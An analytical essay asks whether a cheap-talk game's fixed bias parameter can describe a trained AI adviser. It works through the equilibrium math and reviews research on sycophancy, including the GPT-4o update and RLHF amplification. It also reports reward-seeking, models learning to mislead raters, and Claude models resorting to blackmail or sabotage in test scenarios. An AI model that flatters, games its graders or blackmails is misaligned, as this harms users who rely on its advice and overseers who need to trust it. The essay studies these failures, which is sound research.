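# Whether a trained model's objective can be treated as a fixed bias parameter

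## The bias parameter and what it assumes

Cheap talk, in game theory, is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff, that the listener cannot verify and that binds nobody. In models of it, a sender knows some fact, and a receiver who does not know it has to make a decision that matters to both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments, lists applications to legislative debate, stock reports, credit ratings and central-bank announcements. In the standard model, one number, the bias parameter b, represents the whole conflict of interest. It is a constant gap between the action the sender wants and the action best for the receiver, and the theory uses it to derive how much the sender will reveal. Analysts have lately begun to model AI systems as the sender, and it is not obvious that b can represent the misalignment of a trained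 model.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in the chatbot ChatGPT, shows the difficulty. The update added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought several changes together had caused this sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), and that the ratings had probably amplified it.

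Suppose a user asks such an adviser what share of her savings to put into a new business. Let θ be the wise share and a the share she invests. Past users gave better ratings to encouraging answers, so the adviser's answers push her somewhat above θ. An analyst who knows the theory will want to write "b = 0.04", meaning four percentage points too much, and calculate from it how precise the advice will be and how much the user can still learn from it.

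Some analysts already reason this way. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) start from recommender systems that optimise for engagement and sales assistants that optimise for purchases, and represent the misalignment as b. In their experiments they state b in the language model's prompt, so the bias comes from an instruction rather than from training. They prefer cheap talk to Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a disclosure policy before learning the facts, because an AI adviser speaks after seeing its input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also treats chatbot advice that the user does not check as cheap talk, and traces its risks to sycophancy and to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its output is scored.

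### The game

The model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, whose title the later survey borrowed. Thomas Schelling had noted in 1960 that talk works differently between partners than between opponents. According to Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Crawford and Sobel studied the cases in between.

In the version that most applications use, the state θ can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The sender learns θ and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and picks an action a. The payoffs are:

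- receiver: −(a − θ)²
- sender: −(a − θ − b)², with b > 0

The receiver does best when a = θ, and the sender when a = θ + b. The message itself appears in neither payoff, which is what "cheap talk" means here. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for sending messages and one for responding to them, such that neither party gains by changing its own rule and the receiver infers from each message exactly what the sender's rule warrants. With squared losses, the receiver's best response to a message is the average of the states in which the sender would send it.

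Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw θ would report θ + b and get its favourite action, and a receiver who understood this would stop believing the reports. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and b = 3/16. A truthful sender at state 0 misses its ideal action by 3/16, but by reporting 1/4 it misses by only 1/16. When states are this far apart, honesty is still an equilibrium if b is small enough, because even the smallest lie would move the action further from the sender's ideal. A continuum of states rules out honesty for every positive b, because the sender can always exaggerate slightly.

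The sender still conveys some information. It wants a higher action when the state is higher, so if it is indifferent between two actions at one state, it prefers the higher action at every higher state and the lower action at every lower state. The states that lead to any given action therefore form an interval. At the state of indifference, the receiver's and sender's ideal actions both lie between the two actions, so the actions are at least b apart, and only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1. The result is a partition equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which interval, or cell, contains the state. Crawford and Sobel's original proof that these equilibria exist contained mistakes. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to some steps in the original and a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

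### How b fixes the cells

Take three neighbouring boundaries x < y < z, so that one cell runs from x to y and the next from y to z. A receiver who learns only the cell chooses its midpoint, which is (x + y)/2 for the lower cell and (y + z)/2 for the upper one. A sender whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between these two actions, for otherwise senders just to one side of y would want to switch messages. Indifference means that the sender's ideal action, y + b, lies halfway between them:

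y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each cell is thus 4b longer than the one below it. They get longer because the sender has an incentive to exaggerate. The receiver can interpret a claim that the state is low fairly precisely, because it runs against the sender's interest. But an exaggerating sender would claim a high state anyway, so that claim has to cover a wide range of states to keep the sender from misusing it.

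If there are N cells and the first has length ℓ, the lengths must add up to 1:

1 = Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), so ℓ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N

The first cell needs a positive length, and this requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest whole number that satisfies the inequality is

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two cells require 2 < 1/(2b), that is, b < 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4 only babbling is left, an outcome in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

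For the savings adviser with b = 0.04, the bound 1/(2b) is 12.5. The maximum is therefore four cells, since 4 × 3 = 12 is below the bound and 5 × 4 = 20 is above it. The first cell has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each cell is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the user responds to the four possible messages by investing 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755 of her savings. The boundary at 0.18 is correct because the adviser would like her to invest 0.22 there, which is 0.125 away from both 0.095 and 0.345. If the wise share is 0.60, she learns only that it exceeds 0.51 and invests 0.755, well above even the 0.64 the adviser wanted.

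Her expected loss is the sum of the cubed cell lengths divided by 12, about 0.0132. Under babbling, she would invest half her savings whatever the adviser said, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. Biased advice in four cells therefore removes about five-sixths of the loss from having no advice. The adviser's expected loss always equals hers plus b², here 0.0148. If the adviser could have committed to honesty beforehand, it would have lost only b² = 0.0016. Its inability to commit therefore raises both expected losses by the same amount, 0.0132.

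The values that Hasani Balyani and colleagues computed for four levels of bias show how quickly the cells disappear. The last row follows from the same formulas.

| b | Most cells possible | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

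### Many equilibria

Four cells is the maximum for b = 0.04, but there are also equilibria with three, two, and one. The one-cell equilibrium exists because a receiver who ignores all messages gives the sender no reason to put information into them. Three cells give the user a loss of 0.0135, only slightly more than four cells do, because the smallest of the four covers one state in a hundred.

Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most cells. Crawford and Sobel's reason was that both parties prefer it before the sender learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, found this unconvincing because a sender who already knows the state may well prefer a different equilibrium. At θ = 0.46, the savings adviser wants an action of 0.50, which is the action under babbling. They proposed instead that a sender at the lowest state should not wish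 it could prove its state to the receiver. At θ = 0 the adviser wants 0.04, and proof would bring an action of 0, a miss of 0.04. Under four cells the action is 0.005, which misses by 0.035, so the adviser would not want to prove its state. Under three cells the action is about 0.087, which misses by 0.047, so it would. In the uniform-quadratic game, only the equilibrium with the most cells meets this criterion. Chen and colleagues also showed that equilibria in which higher states bring higher messages and higher actions meet it if lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff, or if there is a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply credulous.

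### What the model predicts

Five predictions follow, and they can be tested on trained systems.

1. Reports are coarse. The sender distinguishes a limited number of cells, and they widen in the direction of its bias.
2. Less information passes as b grows, and none once b reaches 1/4.
3. No sender with b above 0 reveals the state fully, provided the state varies continuously.
4. The same b is compatible with several outcomes, and babbling is always among them.
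5. The receiver is not fooled on average. Within each cell her action equals the mean of the states in it, so she sometimes invests too much and sometimes too little, with no net drift toward what the sender wants.

Because the game has many equilibria, the theory is harder to refute than it appears from the formulas. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that a sender that conveys fewer cells than the maximum may just be in a less informative equilibrium, whereas no equilibrium permits a sender to convey clearly more. The prediction about growing b also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. Crawford and Sobel proved this prediction assuming that the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most cells.

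### The assumptions inside the number

Writing b into the sender's payoff commits the analyst to more than a claim about size.

The bias b is exogenous, meaning that the parties' payoffs are set before they interact and nothing the receiver does changes them. In the derivation, she adjusts to a fixed b. A user who rates the adviser's answers may instead change its bias if her ratings help to produce the next version of the adviser.

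The bias b is also constant across states. The formula for N depends on the term 4b being the same at every boundary. This assumption belongs more to the worked example than to the theory, since Crawford and Sobel's general model lets the gap vary and requires only that the sender's ideal action always lie above the receiver's. If the gap varies, a single number can no longer describe it, and if it changes sign, the general result no longer applies. A gap that varies with the state is a divergence β(θ), such as that of an adviser that encourages the timid and restrains the reckless.

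Both parties know b, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Chen and colleagues write, "All aspects of the game except t are common knowledge", where t is the state. The receiver uses b to work out what range of states a message covers, and the sender expects this when it chooses its message. A user who has never considered how her adviser was trained cannot do this calculation. If she takes its words at face value, she can be fooled on average after all.

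The parameter b also expresses a preference over the receiver's actions. The sender's payoff depends on a and θ, and words matter to the sender only for what they lead the receiver to do. This is perhaps the assumption furthest from what anyone observes in a language model. Training might leave a model with a habit of warm phrasing that persists whatever the user does with her savings. Such a habit could push a credulous user's action upward by 0.04, and an analyst could record the push as b. But the indifference condition would not apply to the habit, because it describes a sender that compares two actions and picks the message that leads to the better one.

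Finally, the payoff contains a single a, and the sender tailors its message to one receiver whose inferences it can anticipate. A deployed model speaks to many people, who differ in what they want and in how they interpret its messages.

### How a language model acquires its behaviour

Whether these assumptions suit an AI adviser depends on how developers train it. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other material through the network and adjusts the weights until the model captures the patterns in it. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet a good adviser.

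Post-training turns it into one. Developers typically begin with examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then move to reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes this step, developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust its weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings are the reward, and whatever supplies them is the grader. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, a program can be the grader. For advice, the reward usually depends on human preferences, either directly or through a second model that predicts them. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and how much each one counts shapes the model's behaviour.

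The developer freezes the weights at release. Conversations with the adviser do not change them, so the user who asks about her savings gets the same weights as everyone else on that version. Behaviour can still vary with the text the model receives. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. Developers also collect feedback after release and train the model again. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

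This procedure does not write the reward into the model as a goal. Reward determines which way the weights move, and the learned objective is whatever the resulting model's behaviour aims at. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall two well-known mismatches between the two from earlier research. In one, a game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right. In the other, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked correct on their training data. A model may also come to aim at the grader's approval itself, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's intention. To tell them apart, the researchers had to change what copies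 of a model believed about the grader and check whether their behaviour changed to match. High reward does not show that a model represents reward at all, since a model can score well without any notion of being graded.

For the savings adviser, an analyst might call either of two gaps b: the gap between what earned reward in training and what served the user, or the gap between the model's learned objective and what serves the user. Suppose that every user in training hoped to hear a figure 0.04 above the wise one and rated answers accordingly. The first gap was then 0.04. A model could have earned top ratings by adding 0.04 to its best estimate, by repeating the figure the user seemed to hope for, or by working out what a grader would approve. All three methods produce the same answers for users like those in training, but not necessarily for a pessimistic user who hopes for less than is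 wise. With that user, the first model still overstates, the second understates, and the third's answer depends on what it thinks the grader would approve. Crawford and Sobel's sender acts on its own payoff, so b has to describe the learned objective, which cannot be identified from the ratings data alone.

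## How the receiver's feedback creates the divergence

Users ask the savings adviser how much to invest because they do not know, and the same users rate its answers. Suppose one of them thinks that about half her savings would be right. The adviser gives her a figure and its reasons. She can check some of these, such as the arithmetic and the rent on the premises, but not how many customers will come, so for that she relies on what she already believed. She gives a good rating if the figure is close to the estimate she ends up with. Training makes well-rated answers more likely, so over many ratings the adviser's figures move toward what users like her find plausible.

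The divergence can arise even when nobody wants bad advice. The user rates the advice as well as she can, and the developer rewards what users rate highly. But if her estimate errs in a predictable direction, the reward errs in the same direction, and training steers the adviser's behaviour toward the wrong figure.

### What partial checking does to the sender's aim

A small model makes the size and shape of the error explicit. It is the author's own illustration and comes from no published source. Let μ be the rater's prior mean, the share she would have guessed before checking anything. Her checks give her a noisy reading of the wise share, θ + ε, where the error ε is zero on average. She combines the two:

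estimate = w(θ + ε) + (1 − w)μ

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount she can check. She scores a decision a by how close it comes to her estimate, again with squared losses. Averaged over ε, the score is

−(a − wθ − (1 − w)μ)² − a constant

An adviser that knows θ and μ, and that training has pushed as far as the ratings allow, therefore aims at wθ + (1 − w)μ. Subtracting θ gives the divergence:

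β(θ) = (1 − w)(μ − θ)

If w = 0.75 and μ = 0.5, the adviser aims at 0.8 when the wise share is 0.9, a divergence of −0.1. When the wise share is 0.1, it aims at 0.2, a divergence of +0.1. The average divergence is zero if all states are equally likely. The adviser's aim is pulled toward what the receiver already believes, with no constant offset, but this still harms the receiver. A receiver who took the action the adviser aims at would have an expected loss of 0.0052, compared with 0.0016 if the adviser always aimed 0.04 too high.

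This can happen even if the rater is rational. With a suitable w, her estimate is the best anyone could make from what she has checked, and her errors cancel across all the cases that look alike to her. But the adviser knows θ, so it can predict that she will guess too low whenever θ is high.

If the users are optimists with μ = 0.66, the average divergence is 0.04, the same as in the earlier calculation with a constant bias. But the divergence runs from +0.165 at θ = 0 to −0.085 at θ = 1, and above θ = 0.66 the adviser favors figures that are too low. An analyst who averaged the adviser's errors and wrote "b = 0.04" would get the direction wrong in a third of cases. Because the divergence changes sign, what the adviser would reveal in equilibrium needs a separate analysis. A constant bias needs another source, such as raters who give extra credit for encouragement whatever the facts. If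 they reward figures c above their estimate, then β(θ) = c + (1 − w)(μ − θ), and only c behaves like the bias parameter.

The illustration assumes that the rater scores the advice before she learns how the business turned out, and that the adviser can tell what she believes. It also assumes that the adviser's arguments do not change her estimate. If they do, training can reward the adviser for persuading her as well as for giving figures that match what she already thought.

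### Employees who agree with the boss

Economists described the same distortion among people long before chatbots existed. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge their workers subjectively. A manager wants to estimate something, such as a project's value, and has a worker investigate it. As *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) summarises the contract, the worker earns a reward when his report is close enough to the manager's own estimate. This encourages effort, because both estimates depend on the true value and a careful report tends to be close to hers. It also rewards him for finding out what she thinks and shading his report toward it. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

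The manager's estimate corresponds to the rater's estimate above, and everyone involved is rational. The worker understands the contract and chooses to conform, whereas a language model can conform without that understanding. Whether the model also becomes reward-seeking is a separate question.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that with optimally designed contracts the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully. On their account, the distortion comes from how the contract rewards agreement, so it can be avoided even when the person judging the worker knows less. Whether a developer can write an equally good contract for a model depends on what the grader can observe.

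In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide her estimate, because announcing it beforehand would destroy the worker's reason to investigate. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on Overcoming Bias, points out that the model doesn't explain why real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. People who consult chatbots usually do so too. For example, a user who mentions that she was thinking of about half has told the adviser μ.

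### From a tilt in the ratings to a change in the model

Developers rarely optimise a model directly on users' feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model fitted to raters' choices between pairs of answers, and the developer limits how far training moves the language model from its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how an idealised version of this procedure affects a skew in the ratings.

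The usual reward model gives each answer a score r, so that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Optimisation then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(kr) and rescales, where k measures how hard the developer optimises. In a hypothetical example, a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^k. The model agrees 39% of the time at k = 1 and 68% of the time at k = 4, which is more often than the 60% of comparisons in which raters preferred agreement.

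The starting model matters as much as the raters. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training at k = 4 would raise that to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that the change in any behaviour depends on the covariance between that behaviour and the exponentially weighted reward across the starting model's answers, so optimisation can amplify only what the starting model already does some of the time.

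By the same formula, if the adviser's figures in the savings example initially scatter around θ with variance v, their average after training lies a fraction 2kv/(1 + 2kv) of the way from θ to the rater's favourite. At kv = 0.5 the average is halfway, and the divergence at θ = 0.9 is −0.05 instead of −0.1. With the same raters, optimising harder increases the divergence.

To see whether real reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. Endorsement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where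 endorsement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Since the reward models favoured the correction on most questions, harder optimisation made the model more truthful on most of them.

### How far raters favour agreement

Early evidence strongly implicated human raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to Shapira and colleagues, it also found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training made raters with limited time more likely to approve wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate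 the users who were open to it.

Later measurements suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers acting as users, Chatbot Arena from real users of an open website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The researchers used a language model as judge to separate agreement that the facts warranted from agreement that they did not. The judge matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 test items. The table gives, in percentage points, the probability that the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two minus the probability that it was the less agreeable.

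| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections the most common outcome was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. Rewarding agreement in those cases is not a mistake, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model might still learn to agree more generally. If raters check answers only partially, their preference for agreement should be stronger where they can verify less. Contested moral claims do show larger margins than contested factual ones in every collection, which fits this prediction, but raters who simply like supportive answers on personal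 matters would produce the same pattern. The last row is harder to explain with any single account of raters, because visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured them.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users who rate answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. A rater may favour an answer because it agrees with the person asking or because it agrees with the rater, and these are the same person when the rater wrote the question. A product that learns from its users' ratings relies on people rating answers to their own questions.

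### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update is the best-known case of such a product going wrong. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI says it believes that the update's changes, including the user ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

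User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable user data and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it measured the same user approval that the new reward had been optimising.

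The episode is limited evidence for the causal chain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update or a version of the update trained without the user ratings. Its account makes it likely that user approval contributed, but doesn't establish how much.

### The case for pretraining and imitation

Other researchers doubt that feedback is the main source of sycophancy. They think a model learns to agree with users from its pretraining text, or from the sample answers it imitates in supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, and that preference training on compared answers adds little. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and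 that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But a later rerun of one of those tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that sycophancy comes mostly from the stages before preference training. The study used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on every copy. In all nine pairings of model and test, the copy from before preference training scored at least 92% as high as the copy from after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes emotional validation and the avoidance of direct guidance, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3's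 score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% in that stage and barely changed afterwards.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and Columbia, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked it a thousand multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer, for example by flatly stating that it was wrong. After fine-tuning, the model gave up a correct answer 12% of the time. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, it did so 32% of the time.

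| OLMo 3 (7B): measure of sycophancy | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer under escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Abandons correct answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% | about the same as after DPO |

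Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalate to justifications and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave way to these most of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues used eleven challenges of varying force, on questions the model could already answer. The released model's jump to 93.5% on opinions is hard to explain on either account, since it came in a last stage that rewarded verifiable answers rather than human approval.

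Yao and colleagues found a similar split across 13 versions of models from five families. Base models already shifted their answers toward a claim placed in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But the base models they could test mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user merely said "I don't think that's right", whereas every post-trained version gave way more often than its base. Preference training was not always responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave way most and DPO reduced the tendency, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that base models were much less easily swayed by misleading hints, and they attribute most of the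 susceptibility to alignment training.

Imitation is not cleanly separate from feedback either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data, and those models had themselves gone through preference training. A model that copies their answers may indirectly inherit what human raters rewarded. The 32% that DPO produced in OLMo 3 is also not clean evidence about human approval. Preference training transmitted the sycophancy, but the receivers did not supply the preferences. In half of the main training pairs, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. In the other half, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answers.

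*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the study with the widest coverage, followed 741 saved copies from 30 lines of development. Each copy was given a short moral story and a verdict that the assistant had supposedly already given, followed by a message in which the user stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or said something neutral. Comparing responses to the neutral message with responses to the other two shows how much of a change is due to pressure. In most lines, the average tendency to yield was present before post-training. In OLMo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the developers mixed instruction-like text into the later part of pretraining. Post-training then moved the average up or down by a median of 0.11.

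For models released from a shared base, knowing the base's behaviour reduced the error in predicting which questions the released model would yield on, when faced with an opposing opinion, by at most 15%. Knowing the behaviour of the model's own copy from after preference training reduced it by between 85% and 98%. Two models could therefore share a base and yield about equally often, but on different questions.

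In the cheap talk model, the average divergence corresponds roughly to a single number, and the question-by-question pattern to β(θ). The evidence suggests that the average is often set before any rater compares answers, while the pattern across questions develops largely in post-training. A divergence inherited from old text does not depend on the present receivers' ratings, which partly supports one of the assumptions behind b. But it does not support the assumption that b is constant, because a base model that moves toward whatever the user has claimed already has a divergence that depends on the user's belief, as in the illustration, before any user has rated it.

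### What changes in training have achieved

If preferences between answers can cause sycophancy, reversing them should remove it. Blank and colleagues tested this on the half of the OLMo 3 data that came from one large and one small model. Training on the original labels produced a model that abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. Swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%, compared with 12% before training. The swap is hardly a usable remedy, since it trains the model to prefer a far weaker model's answers, but it is good evidence that the preferences cause the sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the preferred and rejected answers, the ratio of the two models' own sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

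Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples from the roughly 260,000 had only a weak effect. Only 11 examples showed a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. The signal was in slight differences spread across the whole collection, so a developer reading the data for flattery would not have found any examples to delete.

A more direct remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the numerical example above, this penalty equals the reward gap, 0.41. It returns the model to its original 30% rate of agreeing with the false belief but does not reduce it further. The penalty also requires a way to detect, during training, that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the error. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, but they cite Papadatos and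 Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when selecting the best of several.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not automatically remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to make an automated judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote scoring instructions around these values and trained a small model on the judge's scores. Instructions that stressed the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. This increase is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the values to produce one. With randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

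The most successful intervention in these studies concerned a different fault. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude models had resorted to blackmail or sabotage. They traced the behaviour mainly to expectations from pretraining that safety training had failed to override, rather than to anything training had rewarded. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of acceptable conduct in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with examples in which the assistant also explained its values, and also with a much smaller set of conversations in which it gave users careful advice on ethical dilemmas. Selecting examples by the scores of the preference model used for RLHF left the rate above 15%. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at recognising good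 behaviour in such situations. The user who rates savings advice has the same difficulty with the part of the answer she cannot check.

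## When a divergence formed in training can be taken as given

An analyst can treat an adviser's divergence as fixed even if feedback produced it. A stockbroker's bias, for example, may come from a commission scheme that customers' past purchases helped to shape, but an economist will still model it as a constant. Crawford and Sobel's game requires only that nothing in the conversation changes the payoffs. A language model seems to meet this requirement better than a person does, because its weights stay the same even if a user flatters it or argues with it at length. Any divergence that training left in the weights was there before the user asked a question, so the standard analysis applies to each conversation.

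In game-theoretic terms, training and advice are two stages of one game. Once training has settled the payoffs, an analyst can solve the advice stage without knowing how they arose. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses this separation. It describes a training procedure as a technology that determines what a designer believes about b, then studies how the designer should deal with a system whose b no longer changes. Its examples use Crawford and Sobel's payoffs, but its model is not cheap talk, because the AI system takes actions itself and the designer commits in advance to rules that reward or restrict it.

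An individual user can still take the divergence as given when the adviser is regularly retrained, because one user among hundreds of millions has almost no effect on the next version, just as one shopper has almost no effect on the price of bread. An analyst who studies users as a group, or who wants to predict what happens when they all change their behaviour, cannot take it as given, because users together determine it.

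### Retraining and memory

The bias b stays fixed beyond a single conversation only if the developer does not retrain the model on the reactions of the people it advises, and the model does not adapt to those people through memory or the text of the conversation. Some current products violate the first condition, and many violate the second.

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came months apart, but by March 2026 the coding company Cursor was releasing new versions of its model Composer as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. A programmer who rejects an edit in the morning may be working by evening with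 a model trained partly on that rejection. Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests code as the programmer types. Training on users' reactions led one new version of Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and Cursor reports that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Memory has spread more widely. ChatGPT began in April 2024 by saving facts that users told it to remember. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an update in April 2025 added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. A more capable version, which combines information from many conversations, began to reach users on 4 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code also takes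 notes on users' preferences and feedback. An adviser that remembers a user is vegetarian will give her better recipes, but if it also remembers that she has always hoped to invest half her savings, it has her prior belief before she asks anything.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what such information does when the weights stay the same. They gave 14 models a message that invited unwarranted agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before it. A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference. The increase shrank to 2.42 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the matching profile from the message. The users were synthetic,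 so these figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often the problem arises in practice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, also found that memory profiles tend to increase agreement. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it is poor at building profiles.

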